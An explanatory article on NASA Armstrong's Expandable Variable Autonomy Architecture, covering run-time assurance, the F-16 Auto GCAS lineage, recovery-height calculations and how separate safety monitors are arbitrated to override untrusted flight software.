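# NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture and how it arbitrates among safety monitors

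## What is the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, and what problem does it address?

The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) is aircraft software from NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center. It lets a human pilot, an ordinary autopilot or an unverified autonomy program fly an aircraft, and it briefly overrides any of them when a hazard such as rising terrain comes too close. NASA designed it for aircraft ranging from small piloted airplanes to drones with no human in control, and hoped it would show regulators how to approve software that existing certification methods handle badly.

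A small unmanned aircraft might fly a delivery route through hills, with a mission program steering it from one waypoint to the next. A second program compares the aircraft's position and speed with a terrain map to calculate whether the aircraft can still climb or turn to avoid the ground ahead. If the aircraft nears a ridge and is about to run out of room to avoid it, the second program takes control and commands a climb. Once the aircraft has cleared the ridge, the second program returns control to the mission program, which resumes the route.

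Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. It keeps a system safe in operation by monitoring it and switching to a trusted fallback before it crosses a safety boundary. The mission program in the scene is the untrusted function, which flies the mission but has not been verified to the standard its risk demands. The terrain program is a monitor, a small deterministic program that watches for one hazard. The climb is the recovery maneuver, and the switch is the component that determines which program's commands reach the autopilot. Mark Skoog, Armstrong's principal investigator for autonomy, led EVAA's development. His briefing slides, *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, map a test flight on which control passed among a waypoint follower, a monitor for airspace boundaries and a monitor for the ground.

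*Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016) uses "untrusted" for any component whose certification falls short of what the whole system requires. The term refers to missing evidence and implies nothing about quality, so a cheap autopilot can be well made and still be untrusted.

A monitor has to act before the aircraft breaks a safety rule, and the mathematics of run-time assurance makes clear how much before. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the aircraft at any instant by a state *x*, a list of numbers such as position and velocity, and then define two sets of states. The constraint set *C*_A holds every state that breaks no rule at this moment:

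*C*_A = { *x* : φ_i(*x*) ≥ 0 for every rule *i* }

For a terrain rule, φ could be the aircraft's height above the ground minus a required buffer. The safe set *C*_S lies inside *C*_A and holds only states from which a given control law can keep the aircraft out of trouble indefinitely:

if *x*(*t*₀) is in *C*_S, then *x*(*t*) is in *C*_S for all *t* ≥ *t*₀

Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, so its state is in *C*_A, but its state is outside *C*_S because braking can't prevent the crash. A monitor that waited until the edge of *C*_A would always switch too late, so it has to switch at the edge of *C*_S. The location of that edge depends on how sharply the particular aircraft can climb or turn. The guarantee then holds whatever the mission software commands. But it is derived from a model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues point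 out that such a guarantee fails when the real machine departs far enough from the model.

### Why ordinary certification does not fit this software

Certification of airborne software in the United States relies on a standard called DO-178C. Developers write requirements, trace each piece of code to a requirement, test against the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised, a measurement called structural coverage. Code that no test has reached may contain a function that is not in the requirements. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a briefing from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2020) summarizes the aim as showing that the software meets its requirements and does nothing else.

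A neural network breaks this chain early. Its behavior comes from numerical weights set during training, so no line of its code corresponds to a requirement such as "find the runway centerline in low sun". Coverage helps little either, because almost any input sends a typical network through the same multiplications and additions. A handful of tests can therefore exercise all the code and leave most of the behavior unexamined. Cofer's team demonstrated the danger with a network that estimated an aircraft's position relative to the centerline from camera images. To provoke the kind of unsafe behavior that unfamiliar inputs can cause, they trained it only on morning images and then ran it at four in the afternoon.

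Testing alone cannot fill the gap. In commercial aviation, the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure is about one in a billion flight hours, according to Hobbs and colleagues. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need roughly 114 years to accumulate a billion hours, and even a billion hours without a failure would be weak statistical evidence of such a low rate. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) cites an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous control system could take hundreds of billions of hours. Small drones may face a looser threshold, but even a far looser one would require a great deal of flying, and a change to the software puts the earlier results in doubt.

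People often explain all this by calling learned software "non-deterministic", but the example Graham Warwick used to illustrate the term could also describe deterministic software. Introducing Skoog on Aviation Week's podcast *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), Warwick said that conventional avionics always produce the same output from the same input and machine learning does not, though he warned that he was oversimplifying. His example was an aircraft that turns left instead of right because something in its surroundings has changed. That change alters the input, so a deterministic program may also respond with a different turn.

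A trained network with fixed weights normally performs the same arithmetic every time, so it can repeatedly return the same wrong centerline for the same image. Nobody can predict which images will produce a wrong answer, because neither the code nor a feasible number of tests reveals it. Some software is non-deterministic, such as a planner that draws random samples, and a program that keeps learning in flight may respond to the same input differently from one day to the next. These properties make errors harder to predict, but they aren't the source of the difficulty.

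NASA's own terms changed in this direction. Skoog's 2016 slides, *Traveler Trustworthy Autonomy*, show an "Indeterministic System" inside a "Deterministic Safety Net". Later slides label the inner system "Complex System", and Hook and Skoog later label it "Complex or Untrusted System" in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. The last label is the most accurate because it covers software that is unverified for any reason, including cost.

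Cost was a motivation from early on. Hook and colleagues, who included staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Air Force Research Laboratory, wrote that installing a simple two-axis autopilot with no machine learning in a Cessna 182 cost $20,000 to $25,000. That was sometimes more than the airframe was worth, and they blamed certification for much of the weak business case. Cheap autopilots already existed for experimental aircraft, but they lacked the paperwork and testing behind a certified product.

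### The bet on a small safety net

EVAA concentrates verification on the monitors, the switch and the recovery maneuvers, and holds the mission software to a lower standard. Under the scheme of Hook and colleagues, if a failure could kill someone, the trusted parts must meet level A, the most demanding level for civil aviation software, but the untrusted function need not. Since the monitors watch what the aircraft does, the safety proof does not depend on how the mission software reaches its decisions. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that verifying safety gets no harder as the mission software grows more complex, and that developers can change that software without repeating the safety verification.

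Hook and colleagues defend letting software fly without exhaustive testing on the grounds that no flight software, even certified software, is exhaustively tested. Conventional certification uses quality steps and checklists to raise confidence in code. Run-time assurance is another way to raise that confidence, and Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) list it with formal methods and advanced simulation among the promising approaches for increasingly autonomous aircraft.

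Run-time assurance is worthwhile only if the monitors and backups are easier to verify than the learned component they guard, and Cofer asks whether engineers can define ones that are. This looks feasible for terrain, because a map gives the height of the ground, the aircraft's climb performance is measurable, and engineers can write "do not hit the ground" as an inequality. The centerline task is harder, because a monitor needs its own way of finding the centerline. Cofer's design used satellite positioning, conventional image processing and inertial measurement for this, all with algorithms that traditional methods could verify. The argument for run-time assurance is much weaker where no such independent check exists.

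Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should add to some existing confidence in the main controller and cannot replace it. A delivery drone whose mission program keeps steering toward hillsides might avoid every crash but never complete a delivery. A marked-up edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), an industry standard that grew partly out of NASA's work, also preserves the 2017 wording. Under that older wording, repeated recoveries on one mission are a possible sign that the protected software is performing badly.

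### Why several monitors

Besides terrain, an aircraft must avoid other aircraft, obstacles and forbidden airspace, and it must find somewhere to land if its engine fails. Hook and Skoog reject using a single monitor for all these hazards, which they call the "mother of all" monitor. Skoog told Aviation Week that such a monitor would itself become complex and "just as difficult to certify as an artificial intelligence system".

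EVAA gives each hazard its own monitor because this requires far fewer test cases. Suppose engineers sort each of six hazards into ten situations worth testing. Testing one hazard at a time takes 60 cases, but an algorithm that considers all six together must be tested on every combination, which takes a million. Skoog compares using separate monitors to the scan that flight instructors teach, in which a pilot checks the ground, then the traffic, then the next concern. He argues that considering everything at once suits mission planning but is untenable in an emergency with seconds to spare.

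Multi-monitor run-time assurance uses several separate monitors that feed one switch. Separating the monitors makes each one easier to test, but the switch must still handle combinations of their requests. In Skoog's example, an aircraft has traffic on one side and rocks on the other. The traffic monitor commands a turn toward the rocks, while the ground monitor commands a turn toward the traffic. Each is correct about its own hazard, and a switch with only two positions, mission and recovery, cannot choose between them. EVAA therefore needs a switch with a position for each monitor and a rule for choosing among them. NASA calls the component that applies this rule the Moral Compass. It gives control to the monitor that reports the worst consequence if its request is not met.

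NASA treated whether simple monitors stay simple in combination as an empirical question. According to Skoog's slides, one objective of the first phase of development was to evaluate how the monitors interact in flight when the designers have built in no integration between them.

### What "expandable" and "variable autonomy" mean

"Expandable" means that engineers can add or remove monitors, sensors and aircraft models. According to NASA's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page on Armstrong's research, these changes require minimal new verification. To support this, each module handles a single safety function, and the aircraft performance model is separate from the rest of the software, so engineers can move EVAA to another airplane by replacing the model. Skoog told Aviation Week in 2021 that his team could probably add weather avoidance, which EVAA then lacked, in under four weeks. This was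 a developer's estimate for getting the function running in a simulator. A short coding time does not reflect the work of handling possible conflicts between a new monitor and the existing ones.

"Variable autonomy" refers to who or what flies the aircraft. In a piloted airplane, EVAA leaves the pilot in command until a monitor has to take control. In a remotely piloted aircraft, the same monitors protect against operator mistakes, and in an aircraft with no pilot and no radio link, they limit what the mission software can do. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* describes the two ends of this range as added automatic safety for modern piloted aircraft and "link-less operations" for unpiloted ones. Because EVAA's monitors can override the pilot's commands, even a well-trained pilot may be the untrusted function. In Hook and colleagues' autopilot scheme, the autopilot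 is the untrusted function and the human pilot provides the recovery.

### From a quadrotor to Resilient Autonomy

EVAA grew out of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 fighter moments before it would hit the ground. Armstrong had worked on automatic safety systems since the mid-1980s, and Skoog had worked on the F-16 system before turning to autonomy.

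The name appears in a NASA project record, *Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture Project*, dated October 2011 to October 2012. NASA wanted an autonomous piloting system that could learn, with deterministic systems above it to prevent catastrophic errors, so that the learning parts could qualify at a lower certification level. The team intended to test it on a small quadrotor in an indoor mock-up of a city center. If a motor failed, the aircraft would use maps of buildings and population density to choose a landing or crash site. The University of California at Berkeley and Stanford University worked on algorithms, and the FAA took part in the certification process. According to the record, the system limited flight decisions during quadrotor flights when a ground collision was imminent.

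According to *Traveler Trustworthy Autonomy* (Skoog 2016), a conference talk abstract, the work ran on small internal NASA grants for about three years before January 2016. It then grew into a project named Traveler, with NASA's Langley Research Center, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the FAA as partners. Traveler's guiding vision was a drone that would answer an emergency call from the wilderness by planning and filing its own route, flying medical supplies to an injured person and then connecting that person with medical staff. The team planned one demonstration outside restricted airspace for early 2017 and another for early 2018, in which the aircraft would fly part of a mission without a radio link or a safety pilot. Flight testing of EVAA itself began in May 2017. Hook and Skoog call the 2015 to 2017 work the first phase of EVAA, although the name and the basic idea are older.

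The second phase was Resilient Autonomy, a joint project of NASA, the Defense Department and the FAA that the Office of the Undersecretary of Defense for Research and Engineering funded in 2019. Skoog led it, with Kia Miller as project manager and Nelson Brown as chief engineer. The project aimed to test how mature the technology was and to inform the FAA's airworthiness requirements with a working example. The team prepared to fly EVAA on the HQ-90, a drone of about 120 pounds that takes off vertically and cruises on wings, but the COVID-19 pandemic kept the team from completing the flight tests, according to NASA's article on the project's results. Much of the evidence from this phase comes from simulators. Warwick's *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software* reported that NASA had delivered the software to several other agencies for possible use. *Design and Evaluation of Expandable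 Variable-Autonomy Architecture's (EVAA) Intent Manager Interface* (2022), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes the laboratory's work with Armstrong that year on the interface that shows people what EVAA intends to do.

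## What did it inherit from the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance?

EVAA's ground monitor is a reworked version of Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force has flown on F-16s since 2014. It also inherited that system's design principle of not interfering with the pilot until the last moment when a recovery is still possible.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, or nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet to wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

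### How the system decides when to act

Throughout the flight, Auto GCAS repeats the chain of functions laid out in Skoog's slides. The software reads the aircraft's position and motion and the state of the surrounding air. It scans a stored terrain map around the aircraft's current and projected position, picks out the relevant terrain and reduces it to a simpler profile. It also predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery maneuver began immediately. Then it compares the path with the profile, allowing for errors in both. If the path clears the ground with some margin, the pilot keeps control and the cycle starts again. When no margin remains, the software commands the recovery.

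Auto GCAS can wait to intervene because it predicts the recovery path. A pilot diving at a practice target is on course to hit the ground for most of the dive, so a system that projected only the current course would interrupt every attack run. Auto GCAS lets the dive continue as long as a pull-up would still avoid the ground.

In an Air Force thesis, *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, Trombetta (2016) explains that such systems use a stored map because radar altimeters and forward-looking radars reveal little about terrain far ahead or off to the side, where the escape may lead. Trombetta's map used elevations that a space shuttle radar measured in 2000, with a vertical accuracy of about nine meters and the largest errors over steep ground. Over forest, the radar often measured the treetops, which is a safer error because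 it makes the ground look higher than it is.

According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the F-16 recovers by rolling to wings level and then pulling 5 g. Accounts differ on how much control the pilot keeps during the maneuver. NASA writes that the system warns the pilot, locks the controls if the pilot does nothing, and returns full control once the aircraft has cleared the nearby terrain. But Lockheed Martin mentions a pilot override, and reports that the student in the 2016 rescue woke during the maneuver and pulled harder. The F-16 system therefore does not lock the pilot out completely.

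### The latest safe pull-up

A simplified calculation shows where the last moment lies. Suppose an aircraft dives toward flat ground at speed *V* and angle γ below the horizon. For a delay of *t* seconds, while it rolls level and builds up lift, it continues straight down the same line. Then it pulls up along a circular arc at load factor *n*, the ratio of lift to weight:

*R* = *V*² / (*g*(*n* − 1))

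height lost = *V* *t* sin γ + *R*(1 − cos γ)

Here *R* is the radius of the arc and *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 32.2 feet per second squared. The formula uses *n* − 1 because one unit of lift holds the aircraft up and only the remainder bends its path. The table assumes an illustrative delay of 1.5 seconds.

| Dive | Load factor | Arc radius | Lost during delay | Lost during pull-up | Total height needed |
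|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 knots, 45° | 5 | 3,542 ft | 716 ft | 1,037 ft | 1,753 ft |
| 400 knots, 45° | 3 | 7,083 ft | 716 ft | 2,075 ft | 2,791 ft |
| 600 knots, 60° | 5 | 7,969 ft | 1,316 ft | 3,984 ft | 5,300 ft |

In the top row, the aircraft has to begin its recovery at least 1,753 feet above the ground, plus a buffer for map and navigation errors. This height is the edge of the safe set from the previous section, for one aircraft and one maneuver. A weaker pull raises the height by more than 1,000 feet. Speed affects it more than the strength of the pull does, because the arc's radius grows with the square of speed.

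The steepest dive in the table is close to the one in 2016, when the jet fell 9,000 feet in ten seconds. That is 900 feet per second, or more than 530 knots straight down, so the jet must have sped up well beyond the roughly 400 knots that Hobbs and colleagues give for the turn. A recovery height calculated at the start of that dive would have been far too low by the end, so the software has to keep recalculating it.

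The circular arc is an approximation. In a steep dive, less of the aircraft's weight acts against the pull, so its path bends a little more tightly than a circular arc. For a constant speed and load factor, the exact height lost in the pull-up is (*V*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)]. For the top row, this gives 1,001 feet instead of 1,037. A real aircraft may also gain speed in the pull-up and lose more height than either formula gives.

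### Why avoiding collisions ranks last

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked avoiding ground collisions only third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. According to the FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction*, the system does nothing if it cannot confirm that the danger is real and that its maneuver would help. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) also ranks preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft.

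Doing no harm comes first because a takeover based on bad data could endanger an aircraft that was flying safely. Skoog's chain therefore includes one integrity check before the decision to evade and another during the evasion. Avoiding nuisance activations, which are takeovers that a competent pilot would judge unnecessary, comes second because pilots who experience many of them switch the system off and lose its protection. Nuisance activations can also distract or disorient the pilot. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) warns that premature activations damage trust as well.

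These priorities make Auto GCAS take over very late. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), it maneuvers only after a human pilot would have done so. It must still act early enough for a pull-up to work. In a 45-degree dive at 400 knots, the jet loses 477 feet every second, so each extra second of safety margin moves the takeover 477 feet higher, toward heights where pilots maneuver on purpose.

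Whitcomb and colleagues used a Pilot Activated Recovery System, in which the pilot instead of the software triggers the automatic recovery, to help define a nuisance. EVAA's developers reused the idea to predict how much space each escape needs. Nelson Brown, the project's chief engineer, told NASA that pilot-triggered maneuvers show how an aircraft and its autopilot respond, and that his team builds its predictive models from them.

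Under this ranking, the system may not respond to some real emergencies when the data are doubtful. On the F-16 this drawback looks small. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of the F-16 deaths in which a controllable aircraft flies into the ground. This is a developer's estimate for a jet that can pull up hard. An aircraft with a weak climb must start its recovery much earlier, perhaps before its pilot sees any danger, which can leave no moment when the system can act without interrupting the pilot and still avoid the ground.

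The right to override caused a similar conflict between safety and pilots' wishes. Pilots insisted on final authority, so the team testing an early version at first let them override the system at any time. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center, testing changed that view. Skoog recalled that even a slight push in the wrong direction carried the aircraft through the minimum altitude the system was protecting.

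### From test aircraft to service

That early version flew on the AFTI/F-16, a research fighter named for the Advanced Fighter Technology Integration program. According to *NASA Pioneers Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the team flew more than 556 test maneuvers in 49 flights in 1997 and 1998, including dives toward the ground and mountainsides. They also looked for standard combat tasks that the system might disrupt.

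Accident statistics created the pressure to field it. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered a 50 percent cut in fatal aircraft mishaps, and Trombetta writes that the resulting safety council judged that training had already done all it could to prevent this kind of crash. Flight tests on an F-16D ran at Armstrong from 2009 to 2010. According to Air Combat Command, the team made 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure.

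The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. More than 600 F-16s had it by 2016, and the F-35 followed in 2019. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers.

By the newest published count, the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin gives these figures on its website, and Tal Galaor, who heads the company in Israel, repeated them as a minimum at a conference, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (December 2, 2026). The Air Force laboratory's undated page lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

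Older totals differ partly because they count different things:

- Hook and Skoog credited the system with nine "life saves".
- NASA's article on EVAA's development counted ten pilots, with one more case under review.
- The Air Force Research Laboratory, AFRL, counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020.

Where a source gives both numbers, pilots outnumber aircraft by one, presumably because one of the rescued jets carried two people.

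The rescue record is good evidence that the recovery works in real emergencies. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at AFRL, says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the Air Force's F-16 Block 40/50 aircraft. But all the counted rescues involved F-16s, so they are stronger evidence for EVAA's general method than for how well it works on a Cessna or a drone.

### What slower aircraft needed

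An F-16 has so much thrust for its weight that a single escape maneuver, straight ahead and up, can work almost everywhere. Trombetta argues that heavy aircraft need a choice of maneuvers to suit the terrain. Light airplanes and small drones need one too, because they often cannot outclimb a rising slope.

For example, a light airplane might be flying at 100 knots up a canyon 3,000 feet wide, 500 feet from the right wall. A ridge 2,000 feet above the airplane closes the far end. If the airplane climbs 500 feet per nautical mile, a straight climb over the ridge must begin four nautical miles before it, nearly two and a half minutes away. A monitor that could only command a straight climb would have to take over there, although the pilot would still have plenty of room to turn around.

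The airplane can also escape by turning. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the radius is *V*²/(*g* tan φ), or about 885 feet at 100 knots and 45 degrees, so reversing course takes about 1,770 feet of width. The airplane has 2,500 feet to its left and only 500 to its right, so it has room to turn left but would hit the canyon wall if it turned right. As long as the canyon stays this wide, the monitor can wait to turn left until the ridge is less than half a nautical mile away, which would be too late to clear the ridge with a straight climb.

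The rule behind this example is simple. Let τ_left, τ_ahead and τ_right be the time remaining before each escape stops clearing the terrain. The monitor should take over when

max(τ_left, τ_ahead, τ_right)

falls to its safety margin. Adding an escape can never lower the maximum, so it either delays the takeover or leaves it unchanged. A wider choice can therefore save an aircraft that a single escape would not, and it can also reduce nuisance activations. The monitor must still watch for the last escape to expire. If the canyon narrows to less than the width of a turn while the ridge is already too close to climb over, no maneuver remains. Whitcomb and colleagues count flight into a closed canyon among the crashes that such systems exist to prevent.

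Trombetta's algorithm worked in a similar way. It waited until every predicted path hit terrain, then flew the one with the longest time to collision, with a time margin for safety. He compared versions with three and five paths in a real Learjet flying over simulated mountains. He concluded that three paths could be enough if each included a climb, and recommended that the software keep checking the terrain during the escape. A short list of prepared maneuvers is quick to check and easier to test than a method that calculates an ideal escape for each situation, which Trombetta found too slow to run in flight.

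NASA's version, the improved ground collision avoidance system (iGCAS), evaluates escapes to the left, to the right and straight ahead. In a NASA simulation of a Cirrus SR22 light airplane in the Sierra Nevada, its display showed that terrain blocked the escapes to the right and straight ahead but that a left turn would clear the terrain.

According to Hook and Skoog, NASA restructured the software between 2012 and 2017 to make it adaptable to any type of vehicle. Each aircraft needs its own performance model and a coupler, which translates the chosen escape maneuver into autopilot commands.

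Taiwan's long wait for Auto GCAS shows how much work it can take to connect the system to an aircraft's flight controls. Taiwan's older F-16s have analog controls, which the digital system cannot command directly, so Lockheed Martin had to develop a partly digital flight-control computer for them. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reported in January that the defense minister expected installation to begin at the end of 2026, although Taiwan had sought the system since a fatal crash in 2018.

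Small aircraft also have less room for computers. In 2012 NASA ran an adapted version on an Android smartphone aboard a small research drone, and its small-drone work compressed the terrain map with the Global Elevation Data Adaptive Compression System. Compression introduces errors, which is one reason Trombetta tried raw elevation data instead. The aircraft may hit a ridge that the compressed map shows too low, while a ridge shown too high makes the monitor act early and annoy the pilot.

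### Other aircraft, and two hazards at once

Collisions between aircraft are the second largest category of F-16 accidents, at about 24 percent of losses by AFRL's figures. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) uses the same cycle to prevent them. Unlike terrain, another fighter moves and can turn, so the software has to predict the movements of both aircraft. In the Air Force's design, a data link shares each jet's location, speed and altitude with the others so that they can coordinate their escapes.

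AFRL and Lockheed Martin combined the air and ground systems into the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS), which AFRL flight-tested in 2017. The two systems could require conflicting maneuvers, a problem EVAA would later face with more hazards. If two jets converge during low-level combat practice, the quickest way for one to avoid the other may be to roll and dive, but avoiding the ground requires leveling the wings and pulling up, which would take it back toward the other jet.

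Because Auto GCAS waits until almost no spare height remains, an evasion from traffic can use up the height that a ground recovery needs. In the 45-degree dive at 400 knots, two more seconds of descent use about 955 feet, more than half the height the entire recovery needs. Two systems that are each safe acting alone at the last moment may therefore be unsafe together, unless one accounts for the other's maneuver before it begins.

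*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a study of collision avoidance on a research F-16, describes integrated systems as combining ground and air collision avoidance. AFRL and Lockheed Martin report that Auto ICAS prevents both kinds of collision, but their accounts do not give the rule it uses to choose between conflicting maneuvers. The 2017 tests therefore show that a combined system can fly, but not how a designer should rank the hazards.

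Auto ICAS then stalled for reasons unrelated to that choice. AFRL said the data link used in the tests was unsuitable for regular service and that a replacement needed high data rates and encryption. Ed Griffin, Lockheed Martin's program manager, also told Aviation Week (*Next Steps For Auto-Integrated Collision Avoidance On F-16*) that the system had no official requirement.

EVAA took over both functions but kept them as separate monitors under the Moral Compass. Skoog told NASA that his team had to rework each algorithm for aircraft other than the F-16.

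## How do the separate monitors and the autonomy core share one aircraft?

EVAA lets only one program steer the aircraft at a time. The mission software and the monitors all run throughout the flight, and each produces its own output. The switch passes one output toward the autopilot and blocks the others.

Six mission functions, listed in a diagram in Skoog's slides, form the untrusted part: takeoff, landing, waypoint following, terrain following, mission planning and route planning in flight. A human pilot or an outside autonomy program can take their place. The trusted part consists of the monitors, the Moral Compass, the switch, and the coupler and autopilot that carry out the chosen command. It also includes the Rules of Behavior, the replaceable logic from which each monitor gets its consequence value.

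Landing complicates this division. Because a landing aircraft descends toward the ground, a terrain monitor with no information about the landing would pull up above every runway. *Ground collision avoidance system (iGCAS)* (Skoog, Prosser and Hook, 2017), NASA's patent on the terrain monitor, solves this with a landing mode that suppresses warnings on a runway approach unless the descent rate exceeds a limit. In the patent, the pilot selects this mode using the controls. An unverified mission program that could select it freely could disable terrain protection anywhere, so an aircraft without a pilot would need some other safeguard, such as a check that a runway lies ahead.

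### One pass through the control cycle

Suppose a small drone is following waypoints toward a hill. Its sensors measure position, speed, attitude, wind and nearby traffic. An input coupler converts the readings to EVAA's format, and the integrity manager checks whether they are plausible. To prepare data for the monitors, the map manager then loads the surrounding terrain, and the trajectory manager predicts the path each available maneuver would follow.

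The waypoint follower calculates guidance toward the next waypoint while the terrain monitor compares the predicted paths with the hill. The monitor detects that the last usable escape maneuver will soon no longer work. It passes details of the coming violation to the Rules of Behavior, which return a consequence, and then submits that consequence with a type of maneuver. In Hook and Skoog's diagram, the mission software also submits a consequence with its guidance, so normal flight and recovery go through the same comparison. The Moral Compass identifies the terrain monitor as having the highest value and sets the switch to it.

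The command coupler turns the selected maneuver into capture values, which are the headings, altitudes or speeds that the autopilot steers toward and then holds. The autopilot moves the controls, the sensors measure the new motion, and the cycle starts again.

| Part | Receives | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| Input coupler | Readings from this aircraft's sensors | Readings in EVAA's format |
| Map manager | Aircraft position | Nearby terrain and features |
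| Trajectory manager | Aircraft state and performance model | Predicted path of each maneuver |
| Mission functions | Route and aircraft state | Guidance and a consequence |
| Monitors | Aircraft and threat data with their uncertainty, maps, predicted paths | Violation details to the Rules of Behavior; maneuver type and consequence to the Moral Compass |
| Rules of Behavior | Violation details | A consequence |
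| Moral Compass | All the consequences | A switch position |
| Command coupler | Selected maneuver or mission guidance | Capture values |
| Autopilot | Capture values | Movements of the controls |

A monitor requests a general maneuver, such as a climbing left turn, and the coupler translates it for the particular autopilot, so the monitors never move a control surface themselves. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), a NASA report, describes the coupler as a hardware abstraction layer, which means that it keeps everything specific to one aircraft separate from the rest of the system. Skoog's diagram lists couplers for four aircraft, including the HQ drone, an experimental Cozy airplane and a towed glider. The same separation helped when the pandemic stopped flight tests. According to NASA, the team connected the real EVAA hardware to X-Plane, a flight simulator that generated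 the sensor signals and supplied an autopilot for EVAA to command.

Reusing an existing autopilot saves work, but the autopilot must fly the maneuver that the trajectory manager predicted. In the previous section's canyon example, the airplane had 2,500 feet of room on its left and needed 1,770 feet to reverse course at 45 degrees of bank. If the monitor assumed that bank but the autopilot limited it to 30 degrees, the turn would take about 3,065 feet and the airplane would hit the canyon wall.

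Every automatic recovery passes through the autopilot, so the autopilot belongs to the trusted part of the system. An owner could not install EVAA on top of a cheap, unverified autopilot and claim that the recovery was verified. Hook and colleagues' earlier scheme for the Cessna did not need a trusted autopilot because the human pilot flew the recovery.

### What each monitor watches

Monitors differ in the data they use, the boundary they protect and the maneuver they request. The last column of this table lists the most realistic test of each monitor.

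| Monitor | Threat data | Boundary | Request | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Stored elevation map | Last escape that clears the ground | Climb ahead, or turn left or right | Flown |
| Obstacles | Stored obstacle data, later cameras | Too little room around the obstacle | Evasion or wider route | Simulated |
| Other aircraft | Radio broadcasts, radar | Last chance to avoid a collision | Immediate evasion | Simulated; outside software flown through EVAA |
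| Well-clear separation | Same as for other aircraft | A wider distance from traffic | Early change of route | Planned for EVAA; flown in a successor |
| Airspace boundaries | Stored boundaries | Imminent crossing | Turn away or new route | Flown |
| Weather | Weather data | Not published | Not published | Design slides for EVAA |
| Privacy, avoidance of people | Not published | Not published | Not published | Design slides |

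Early versions relied on stored data. For the first planned demonstration, Skoog specified in *Trustworthy Autonomy* that data on terrain, obstacles and airspace boundaries would be loaded before takeoff. He left active sensing of obstacles for a later flight. A monitor that relies on stored data cannot avoid a crane put up after the data was collected. The plan for the HQ-90 added stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two views. To find traffic, the drone would carry a receiver for ADS-B, a signal with which many aircraft broadcast their position, as well as a radar and an acoustic detector for aircraft that do not broadcast.

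EVAA has two traffic monitors because an aircraft can fly improperly close to another long before a collision is imminent. "Well clear" means staying far enough away that neither aircraft needs an emergency maneuver. If that distance were 2,000 feet, two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 180 knots would collide 6.6 seconds after reaching it. The well-clear monitor therefore has to act while a gentle change of course is still enough, and the collision monitor handles any conflicts that remain.

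Hook and Skoog's diagram appears to show this difference in what the monitors request. The ground and air collision monitors each request a type of maneuver. The monitors for airspace boundaries, well-clear separation and obstacle spacing seem to work through a re-planner, which submits new mission guidance with its own consequence. The aircraft would then detour around a problem detected early and make an abrupt escape only if the problem was detected late.

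Skoog's slides assign a type of harm to three of the monitors. A midair collision means loss of life, a ground collision means loss of property, and a loss of separation is "behavioral", a breach of good conduct with no immediate damage. This fits a drone over empty country, where a crash destroys only the drone but a midair collision could kill people in another airplane. In a piloted Cessna, a ground collision also means loss of life. The harm from crossing an airspace boundary depends on what is on the other side, such as a nature reserve or a runway.

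### Which monitors have flown

The flights that began in May 2017 tested the ground and airspace monitors with a waypoint follower. Skoog's map of one flight also shows a 600-foot obstacle but lists only those three controllers. The ground monitor seems to have handled the obstacle, so the flight is weak evidence for a separate obstacle monitor. NASA also flew the terrain software outside the full architecture, on a mobile device aboard a small drone, a Cirrus SR22 and the Cozy.

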